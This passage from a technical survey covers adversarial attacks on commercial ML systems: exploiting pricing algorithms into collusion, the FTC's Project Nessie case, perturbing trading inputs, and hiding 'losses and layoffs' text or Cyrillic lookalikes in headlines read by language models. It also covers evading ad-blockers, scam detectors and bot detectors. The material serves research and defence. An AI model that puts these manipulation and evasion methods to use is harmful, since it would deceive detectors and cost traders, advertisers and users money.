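2. It chose further prices that led to pairs it had not yet seen. When none was one move away, it used its records to find the shortest route to one.
3. Once it had recorded every pair it could reach, it searched for the repeating sequence of prices that would earn the most in the long run.
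4. It steered the rival to that sequence and kept repeating it.

Mapping the rival's pricing policy resembles training a surrogate on a black-box model's outputs, but the copy can be exact because there are only a few hundred pairs of prices. The mapping took at most 1,753 rounds, which is about six days if the rival changes its price every five minutes but almost five years if it changes its price once a day. Against two of the three algorithms, the attacker could typically stop mapping halfway and still find the best sequence.

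### Exploiting the rival or enriching it

The table shows profits per round under two strategies. In the first, the attacker maximised its own profit. In the second, which Rocher and colleagues call "adversarial collusion", it raised both firms' profits equally.

| Rival's algorithm | How buyers choose | Own profit: attacker / rival | Adversarial collusion: each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | Everyone buys from the cheaper firm | 0.600 / 0.000 | 0.300 |
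| Klein | As above, but fewer buy at higher prices | 0.243 / 0.000 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | The cheaper firm gets more buyers, not all | 0.363 / 0.229 | 0.255 |

The first strategy earns the attacker more, but a rival that earns nothing will probably change its algorithm. In another test, the rival recovered its profits by retraining. When both sides kept adapting, their profits slowly fell. Adversarial collusion gives the rival less reason to change its algorithm, although only the attacker is trying to collude.

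Rocher and colleagues also tried a strategy that kept the rival's profit within 0.04 of its pre-attack level. The attacker still earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 against the three algorithms. This limit works somewhat like a perturbation budget, because it restricts the change that the victim might notice. But the rival could still find out that it was earning much less than the attacker, so the researchers expect adversarial collusion to last longer.

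When the results are converted into euros, buyers of a medicine that costs €1 to supply paid €16 whether the attacker maximised its own profit or used adversarial collusion. For online access to scientific articles, which costs nothing to supply, buyers paid €12 when the attacker maximised its own profit and €6 under collusion. Collusion was therefore no worse for buyers at any one moment in these two markets, but it could harm them for longer.

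In the third example, hotel rooms cost €50 each to supply. Both firms charged €83 when they colluded. Under the first strategy, the attacker charged €82 and its rival €91. The paper lists their profits under this strategy as €4,700 and €2,700, but these figures are revenues. After costs, the profits are about €1,800 and €1,200.

The harm probably looks larger than it would be in practice, because the firms in the comparison market sell at cost. Real demand also changes from day to day, which would make a rival's pricing policy harder to map. The attack also worked against two rivals, but adding the second raises the number of price combinations from about 625 to 15,625, and a third would raise it to roughly 390,000.

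Rocher and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume it unlawful to program an algorithm to maximise shared profits, unless its owner can justify doing so. Regulators might also treat using a weak algorithm as price signalling, and explain how firms should test their algorithms for robustness. Existing law may not cover adversarial collusion, because European and US rules generally let a firm set its own prices if it doesn't coordinate with others. European law might apply if the manipulated firm knew what was happening, or if the attacker dominated the market.

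### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon in September 2023, alleges that the company did something similar on a large scale. The complaint, quoted by GeekWire, describes a secret algorithm called Project Nessie that identified products whose prices other online stores were likely to raise if Amazon did, raised Amazon's prices on them, and kept those prices high if the other stores followed.

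According to the FTC, Amazon made more than $1 billion in excess profit this way. Tests allegedly began in 2010 (Insurance Journal, 2023), and Gizmodo reports that Amazon used the system from 2015 to 2019. The FTC also says other stores followed the increases at least 20% of the time.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. A spokesperson said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices so low that they were "unsustainable", and that Amazon dropped it years ago because it didn't work as intended. The FTC says in its complaint that Amazon considered the project "an incredible success".

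According to GeekWire, former employees told the Wall Street Journal that when Target held a sale, Amazon and other shops matched its price. They said the shops could all stay at the low price after the sale ended because they were still matching one another.

Both accounts could be partly true. A price increase that others follow can end an accidental price war, but it can also push prices above what competition would have produced. To tell these apart, the court would need to know what the products cost before Nessie raised their prices and what they would have cost without it.

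If the allegations are correct, Nessie only had to predict whether a rival would follow a price increase, not map the rival's whole pricing policy. The prices were real, so this would be strategic pricing. It would also resemble adversarial collusion, because the stores that followed could charge more too.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In September 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed, as Fortune (2024) reported. In March 2025, he rejected New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims that Nessie broke their consumer-protection laws, according to Legal Newsline.

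The trial is due to begin in Seattle on 29 March 2027, without a jury. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides filed answers on 25 November 2026 that will help determine which claims reach trial. The trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone the trial, because a separate California case may also start late.

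### "Gullible" algorithms and the law

Schwartz calls a pricing algorithm "gullible" if it reacts to competitors but can't recognise when a lower price would earn more. B's repricer is an example. With A at £30, B charges £29.70 and earns £582 a day. At £28.90, B would be more than £1 cheaper than A, so it would win all 100 buyers and earn £890, but the repricer never tests that price.

Such rules are common. In 2015, competitor-based algorithms set the prices of about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling items, and Schwartz thinks the share has probably grown since. He argues that a learning algorithm whose competitors all follow it is in nearly the same position as a monopolist, because the whole market moves with its price. His argument is most convincing when competitors match the price or buyers have some loyalty. If every buyer chooses the cheapest seller, an algorithm that rivals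 always undercut will sell nothing unless it also exploits their timing.

US antitrust law depends heavily on whether firms agreed or intended to keep prices high. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways algorithms could help keep prices high, and Schwartz added a fifth.

| Scenario | How prices rise | Position in US law, according to Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on prices, and algorithms carry out the agreement | Illegal under the Sherman Act |
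| Hub and spoke | Competitors use the same supplier's algorithm | Illegal if it serves an agreement |
| Predictable agent | Firms separately choose algorithms that they expect to keep prices high | Outside the Sherman Act, but perhaps an unfair method of competition |
| Digital eye | Advanced algorithms learn to collude without anyone intending it | Existing law has little response |
| Gullible agent | A simple rule follows another firm's price without anyone intending the result | Largely outside existing law |

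Project Nessie doesn't fit neatly into the first four scenarios, because the FTC alleges intent only by Amazon. The FTC therefore relies on its power to prohibit unfair methods of competition and doesn't claim that Nessie broke the Sherman Act.

Schwartz proposes a duty of care, under which firms would have to make sure their repricers are not unreasonably easy to mislead. He compares this with making software companies liable for products that are too easy to hack. The duty would probably require new legislation, but regulators wouldn't have to prove what a firm intended. They could also hold Amazon and Walmart responsible for the repricing tools those companies supply, instead of pursuing thousands of small shops.

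The duty might discourage useful automation or push more sellers towards the same few suppliers, whose similar algorithms could collude more easily. Schwartz thinks these risks are manageable, and argues that making an algorithm even modestly more complex would make collusion much harder. The experiments by Rocher and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since the algorithms they exploited had all learned to maximise long-term profit. A useful standard would have to test how a repricer responds to manipulation, not just whether it uses machine learning.

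### Orders on an exchange

A neural network in a trading program takes in recent prices and orders and outputs a forecast or a decision to buy or sell. An attacker with a copy of the network, or a surrogate for it, can compute a perturbation that turns those inputs into an adversarial example in the strict sense.

In 2020, Micah Goldblum and colleagues studied adversarial attacks on networks for high-frequency trading. These networks can take as input the order book, an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader can change this input by placing orders. The researchers limited the size of the changes to keep the attack cheap.

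Elior Nehemya and colleagues (2021) computed a universal perturbation that an attacker could add to a live stream of share prices. It misled three trading algorithms on later data not used to compute it, and it worked in both white-box and black-box tests.

Both attacks are harder than changing the pixels of a photograph. Someone may accept a misleading order, which leaves the attacker with an unwanted trade, and in the United States it is illegal to place an order intending to cancel it. Altering the price stream requires access to the data on its way to the victim.

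### Headlines altered invisibly

Some trading systems also use language models to judge the news. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured how much money such a system could lose if someone altered its headlines. Their simulated system traded ten large US shares over 14 months, starting with $1 million. Each day it combined two signals for each share:

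score = *w*ₚ · (forecast price change) + *w*ₙ · (average news sentiment over seven days)

A neural network forecast the price from the previous 50 days. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rated each headline from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news). The system combined the forecast and the ratings into a score, using weights *w*ₚ and *w*ₙ that add up to 1. It bought when the score was high enough and bet against the share when it was low enough. Without an attack, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% when it used only the price forecasts.

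The researchers tried two changes that readers wouldn't see. One replaced letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so the system could no longer match the headline to the company. The other added the words "losses and layoffs" in code that hides them from readers. In one test on nine Nvidia headlines, the hidden words lowered the average rating from 0.50 to −0.89. A drop of that size on one day lowers a seven-day average by about 0.2.

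In each trial, the researchers altered the headlines about one company on one day and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for every company on every day it had news.

| Result | Cyrillic letters | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines affected | 99.1% no longer matched the right company | 65.6% switched between good and bad news |
| Average change in the 14-month return | −3.67 percentage points | −3.18 percentage points |
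| The same, on $1 million | −$36,700 | −$31,800 |
| Worst case | −17.7 points, or −$177,000 | −17.7 points, or −$177,000 |

On average, the system remained profitable, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong. The size of the loss depended partly on what the market did afterwards, because one changed trade alters how much cash is available for later ones. Altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 produced the worst loss, while altering Nvidia's the next day raised the final return by 4.6 points. All the trials used the same 14 months of market history, so the averages may not apply to other periods.

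The result varied greatly with the language model. Cyrillic letters changed the return by an average of 0.5 points with OpenAI's o3, 2.0 with GPT-5 and 3.8 with Gemini Pro 1.5. These averages count gains and losses alike, so the average losses were probably smaller. o3 often recognised and corrected the foreign letters. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may correct the letters more reliably.

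The Cyrillic letters make an adversarial example in the strict sense, even though the researchers chose them by hand, because the name looks the same to a person but the model fails to recognise it. The hidden words are a borderline case, because people see no change but the model correctly treats "losses and layoffs" as bad news. The fault lies in the system, which gives the model text that no reader can see.

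Simple filters can stop both of these attacks. The researchers wrote one that turns Cyrillic lookalikes back into Latin letters in under a tenth of a second per headline, and it stopped the first attack every time. A program can also delete hidden text before it reaches the model. But an attacker could instead use other lookalikes, such as a vertical bar for a lower-case L, or print the extra words in the same colour as the background.

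Many systems may lack even the simple filters. Rizvani and colleagues tested four popular scraping libraries, and none corrected lookalike letters by default. Only one removed the hidden text. They also found that three widely used trading platforms did too little cleaning to stop the attacks.

The attacker still has to get the altered headline into the system's news feed, for example by working for a publisher or breaking into its website. The researchers surveyed 27 finance professionals, 16 of whom said that data companies such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare their news. It is not known whether these companies remove such changes. Most of the 27 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. An attacker with that much access could also publish a false story that people can read, as hackers did through the Associated Press's Twitter account, but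 an invisible change would be less likely to attract an immediate correction.

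## Ads and bot traffic disguised from web classifiers

An attacker can change any pixel in a photograph, because any list of valid pixel values is still a picture. Web pages, adverts and browser requests allow far fewer changes. An advert has to load, look right and lead to the advertiser, and a browser request has to describe a browser that could exist.

A classifier for such material often works on features, numbers such as how many elements a page has or how long a web address is. An attacker can compute which features to change, but then has to produce a working page that has them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples*, write the problem as

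minimise distance(*x*′, *x*), such that the classifier no longer labels *x*′ an ad, *x*′ ∈ *F* and *x*′ ∈ *W*

Here *x* and *x*′ are the lists of features before and after the change. *F* contains the lists that make numerical sense, which rules out a page with −3 elements. *W* contains the lists that a working page can produce. Nobody sees the features, so a small distance matters less than it does for a photograph, but the page has to look and work as it did before. Biggio and colleagues faced a similar restriction with PDF files, so they only added material.

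### Adverts that a visual ad-blocker misses

Most ad-blockers compare a page's markup and web addresses with lists of rules. Publishers and ad networks respond by changing the markup. Facebook, for example, kept rearranging the code behind the word "Sponsored" on its ads. It also hid similar code in ordinary posts, so that ad-blockers looking for that code would remove those posts too. Developers hoped to end this contest with perceptual ad-blockers, which look for ads in what the user sees.

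Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues attacked seven visual ad detectors in *AdVersarial* (2018). They called this the first use of adversarial examples on a real web-security problem, which is true if the earlier attacks on email filters don't count. Some of the detectors look for the AdChoices logo, a small icon that many ad networks put on their ads. Others examine individual frames, which are separate parts of a page that often hold ads. One finds ads in a screenshot of the whole page.

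| Detector | Missed without an attack | Change allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing (logo) | 3 of 41 | Up to three transparent rows or columns | 100% |
| SIFT (logo) | 0 of 17 | Euclidean norm of 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition (logo) | 1 of 17 | Euclidean norm of 2.0 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 (logo in a frame) | 5 of 29 | 4/255 | 100% |
| ResNet (ad in a frame) | 21 of 39 | 2/255 | 100% |
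| Percival (ad in a frame) | 3 of 33 | 2/255 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 (whole page) | 6 of 30 | A 99% transparent pattern over the page | 100% |

Both YOLOv3 detectors follow the design of Sentinel, an Adblock Plus project. Adblock Plus had not released Sentinel, so the team trained the detectors itself. To keep the test fair, the members who built the detectors did not communicate with those who attacked them. Percival was available, and the attack on it also worked inside its developers' modified browser.

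Two of the seven detectors, average hashing and SIFT, are not neural networks. Average hashing shrinks an image and records which pixels are brighter than the average. Faint noise hardly affects it, but adding a few transparent rows shifts the whole image. SIFT matches edges and corners. It has no training loss for an attacker to use, so the researchers wrote a substitute score and estimated its slope by trying small changes.

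The whole-page detector posed a harder problem, because no single party controls the screenshot. A publisher can't alter the ads that an ad network inserts, the network can't alter the rest of the page, and neither knows exactly what the other will show. The researchers therefore computed a universal perturbation, *v*, that worked across 200 screenshots of news sites. For each screenshot, the detector proposes 10,647 rectangles and reports those with a confidence above 0.5 as ads. The publisher's objective is

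minimise Σ max(confidence − (0.5 − *κ*), 0), summed over all screenshots and rectangles

The sum reaches zero when every rectangle scores at least *κ* below the threshold. The resulting pattern fits in a 20-kilobyte file that the publisher repeats across the page. The pattern hid every ad in 20 screenshots from sites that the researchers had not used to compute it.

An ad network had less freedom. The researchers found it hard to make one pattern that worked for all ads on all sites, because the detector also relied on page layout. A pattern for ads on the BBC's site, with changes limited to 4/255, succeeded 95% of the time according to the paper's table and 100% according to its text.

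Tramèr and colleagues also made the detector flag content that wasn't an ad. A publisher could use this to identify ad-blocker users by adding a harmless footer that triggers the detector and checking whether it disappears. The footer the researchers built triggered the detector on 19 of 20 pages. In another demonstration, one Facebook user's altered picture made the detector mark a different user's post as an ad. The detector classifies each part of a screenshot using the whole image, so one user's content can change how another's is classified.

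The approach also worked on sound. AdblockRadio, a radio player that uses a neural network to recognise advertising, missed ads after the researchers added noise with about one five-thousandth of the broadcast's power.

### Why the ad-blocker is the weaker side

An ad-blocker runs on the user's computer, so a publisher can download it and inspect its model. This makes the attack white-box, whereas the designer of an adversarial CAPTCHA has to guess which model a bot uses. The publisher can also spend hours preparing a perturbation, while the ad-blocker has to check each page almost immediately on ordinary hardware.

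The ad-blocker is useless if it misses ads, and it breaks the page if it removes real content. Detecting tampering isn't enough to prevent both mistakes, because an altered picture could be an ad disguised as content or content disguised as an ad.

Hiding the model's code would not help much, since a publisher could still query its own copy or train a surrogate. Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change used in training, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that retraining takes far more computation than finding a new attack. Robust networks have improved greatly since 2018, but Wang and colleagues' network, which reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, has about a billion weights, which is a lot to run on every page someone opens.

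### Adverts that must still load

AdGraph, another ad-blocker, works from a map of how a page's elements, scripts and network requests connect, not from the picture. It describes each request with 65 features, which a random forest uses to decide whether the request is for an ad. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

Zhu and colleagues built a tool called A4 to get ads past it. They assumed that the attacker knows the features and the training data and can see AdGraph's verdicts, but can't inspect the model. A4 works as follows:

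1. Train a neural network as a surrogate, using AdGraph's verdicts as the labels. The two agreed on 90% of test requests.
2. Use PGD on the surrogate to compute changes to the 19 features that a publisher can control.
3. Replace impossible values with possible ones. Counts may rise but not fall, because removing something could break the page.
4. Make the changes in a real page and measure all the features again, since changing one often shifts others.
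5. Check AdGraph's verdict. If it still blocks the ad, return to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

The researchers tried this on 2,000 requests for ads.

| Method | Ads that escaped |
|---|---|
| PGD without the constraints | 0% |
| Random changes, corrected once | 32.7% |
| A4, one round | 33.0% |
| A4, up to 20 rounds | 81.2% |
| A4, surrogate trained on a third of the data | 73.1% |

Ordinary PGD had a 0% success rate because no page could have the features it produced, not because AdGraph resisted it. One round guided by the gradient did barely better than random changes. Repeatedly measuring the side effects and correcting for them produced the improvement, although more than 80% of the successful attacks took five rounds or fewer.

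Four students compared 100 altered pages with the originals and found no visible difference in 92 and minor problems in the other eight. The median page took about 2% longer to load, but the average increase was 19%, so a few pages slowed down a lot.

The 81% applies only to ads written into the page's original code, which made up about 60% of the ad requests that AdGraph detected. If AdGraph still blocked all the others, A4 would get about 49% of all detected ads through. Each successful attack took almost 15 minutes to compute on one processor core, so a publisher would have to prepare it in advance. The advertiser's server would also have to recognise the altered web addresses. A4 treats each ad separately, even though a change made for one ad can affect how AdGraph classifies another on the same page. The team tested A4 on its own reproduction of AdGraph because AdGraph's developers had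 not published their trained model.

### A scam detector trained on attacked pages

In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension of the same name that warns people about scam pages such as fake virus alerts, software downloads and prize draws. It takes a screenshot, extracts the text with OCR, and combines the outputs of a small image network and a small language model. Like an ad-blocker, it runs on the user's device, where a scammer can study it. The scammer is also constrained, because the altered page must still frighten or tempt people.

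On unaltered pages, PP3D detected over 99% of scams and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages. It still detected 97.8% of scams from new campaigns that the researchers collected months after the training data.

They then attacked the image network with white-box PGD. An attacker could also change the pixels to make the OCR software misread the page. The researchers simulated these misreadings, rather than computing the pixel changes, by having GPT-4.1 mini distort the extracted text at five levels, from small typing errors to a complete loss of meaning. They paired each higher level with a larger pixel budget and measured how many scams PP3D detected, again allowing 1% false alarms.

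| Pixel budget and text level | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% |
| 2/255, level 1 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| 4/255, level 2 | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| 8/255, level 3 | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| 16/255, level 4 | 56.4% | 98.2% |
| 32/255, level 5 | 4.0% | 99.4% |

The first column of results shows how badly an accurate detector can fail under attack. The results in the second column look almost too good. Part of the reason may be that recognising a scam page is easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, but a detector that does better against the strongest attack than against the next strongest may have learned to recognise the attack's traces. King and colleagues don't say, in describing this test, that they recomputed the perturbations against the retrained model. If they reused the old ones, the test was not adaptive, and a scammer who attacked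 the new model directly would probably do much better.

### Fake visitors from twenty sellers

Publishers can also cheat advertisers, who pay for each view of an ad, by buying cheap bot traffic and charging for the views. To catch this, many sites use a browser fingerprint, the details a browser reveals about itself and its device, such as screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. Bots try to evade detection by changing these details.

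It is hard to measure how often disguised bots get past detectors, because a site normally doesn't know which of the visitors it let in were bots. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) solved this in *FP-Inconsistent* by buying bot traffic. They set up copies of a website at addresses nobody could guess and gave each address to one of 20 sellers who advertised realistic visitors, so every request to an address had to come from its seller. Between September and November 2023, they received 507,080 requests and checked each one with two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD.

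DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) The companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. The figures don't directly contradict each other, because the advertised accuracies cover all traffic, while the researchers deliberately chose sellers who promised to avoid detection. But the results show that a customer can't assume the advertised accuracy will hold against bots designed to evade detection.

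Miss rates varied widely between sellers, which the averages don't show. DataDome missed 2.6% of one seller's requests and 97.1% of another's. BotD missed every request from three sellers and almost none from a fourth. Two sellers got more than 80% of their requests past each detector, though they supplied only about 5,300 requests in total.

The fingerprint mattered more to this evasion than hiding behind unfamiliar internet addresses. About 83% of the requests came from networks that public lists already associate with bots, and many of those still got through. The researchers trained a model to predict BotD's verdict from the fingerprint alone, and it was right 97.7% of the time. A similar model for DataDome was right 81.7% of the time, which suggests that DataDome also relies on other information.

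These bots only had to load a page, so their escape rates might not apply to price-tracking bots. A price-tracking bot has to visit many product pages, and a detector may recognize that pattern.

### Phones that do not exist

The bought bots often sent inconsistent information. Real iPhones had 12 possible screen resolutions, but the requests labelled as coming from iPhones had 83. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and 99.8% of its internet addresses matched European time zones, but only 56% of its browsers' clocks did. Some requests with the same cookie should have come from the same device, but they listed different types of processor.

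Venugopalan and colleagues turned such contradictions into rules. Their program looks for pairs of details that appear in suspiciously many combinations, such as one phone model with dozens of screen sizes. A person then decides which combinations are impossible. Other rules compare requests over time.

| Checks used | Caught with DataDome | Caught with BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
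| Plus contradictions over time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| Plus contradictions within one request | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| Plus both | 76.88% | 70.86% |

The rules caught nearly half of the requests that had escaped each detector, almost entirely by finding contradictions within a single request. They worked nearly as well on the fifth of the data that the researchers had set aside, but that data came from the same sellers, who didn't know about the rules. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a bot with a consistent fingerprint would escape, but they expect consistency to be hard to achieve because so many details depend on one another.

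Some honest visitors also send contradictory information. The rules passed 96.84% of 2,206 requests from students, some of whom had probably been experimenting with disguised browsers. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human requests a day would wrongly flag about 3,200 of them. The rules also flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. The researchers suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, but many bots can get CAPTCHAs solved cheaply (see the section on CAPTCHAs).

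### What operators do on commercial sites

*Him of Many Faces* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, found similar behaviour among bot operators. It analysed 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites between January and June 2021. The security company F5 classified 42.5% of them as bots or fraud. Scraping accounted for about four-fifths of that traffic and for half of all requests to one online shop.

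In the study, calling a bot's fingerprint "adversarial" means only that someone forged it to get past a defence. Operators mostly scraped with simple scripts because these are fast. Such scripts can't run the code that collects most of a fingerprint, so they leave many details blank. Graphics information was missing from 86.2% of the bots' fingerprints, compared with 1.4% of real users'. Other operators automated a full browser or ran one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer.

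Wu and colleagues found that operators handled each browser detail in one of four ways: they left it alone, blocked it, copied a value that real users have, or made one up. The choice depended on what the operator wanted. Scrapers tended to change details often and at random so that no single fingerprint exceeded the site's limit on requests. Fraudsters who wanted to make a purchase in someone else's name copied real browsers more carefully.

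The copying was usually poor. Only about one in six distinct bot fingerprints also appeared among real users. Some operators disguised their bots as ones that websites welcome. Of the requests labeled as coming from Google's crawler, 79% were fake, and most of the fakes had exactly the same fingerprint as the real crawler.

These figures depend on F5's own detector. If a bot copied a real browser well enough to evade the detector, the study counted that bot as a person, so the best imitators are missing from the results.

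### Copied or computed

Adversarial machine learning can work on fingerprints. *Etrigan*, a conference poster by Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues in the same group at Davis, adapted the fast gradient sign method so that it gave each detail only the kinds of value that detail can take. When they used it to alter bot requests that BotD had caught, BotD missed all of them. But the altered fingerprints still contained contradictions, because the method had changed some details without changing others that depend on them. An attacker might avoid this by including consistency in the optimisation, as A4 does for web pages.

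The researchers computed these perturbations themselves. The measurements of real bots include no seller or operator known to have done the same, and the four methods that Wu and colleagues describe need no model of the detector. Impossible iPhones look like the result of careless editing, but they don't prove it, since the computed fingerprints also had contradictions. Nobody has measured what share of real evasion uses adversarial machine learning, but all the evasion documented here is consistent with ordinary imitation, random changes or trial and error. This is also true of ads, where Facebook's documented tricks changed the markup and researchers made the perturbed ads.

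Bot operators have little reason to try anything harder while simple disguises work. DataDome (2025) rated only 2.8% of more than 16,900 domains as fully protected. According to DataDome's *Key findings 2025 global bot security report*, widely used protection tools caught between 6% and 42% of its test bots. DataDome sells a competing product, but its own detector missed nearly half of the bots in the Davis test. Both sets of results suggest that simple disguises often succeed.

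Better consistency checks could change that calculation. Bot-detection companies already use some consistency checks, as Castle's *Fingerprint harvesting in the bot ecosystem* describes. Operators could respond by computing consistent fingerprints, but they could also avoid contradictions without machine learning by reusing complete fingerprints collected from real browsers.
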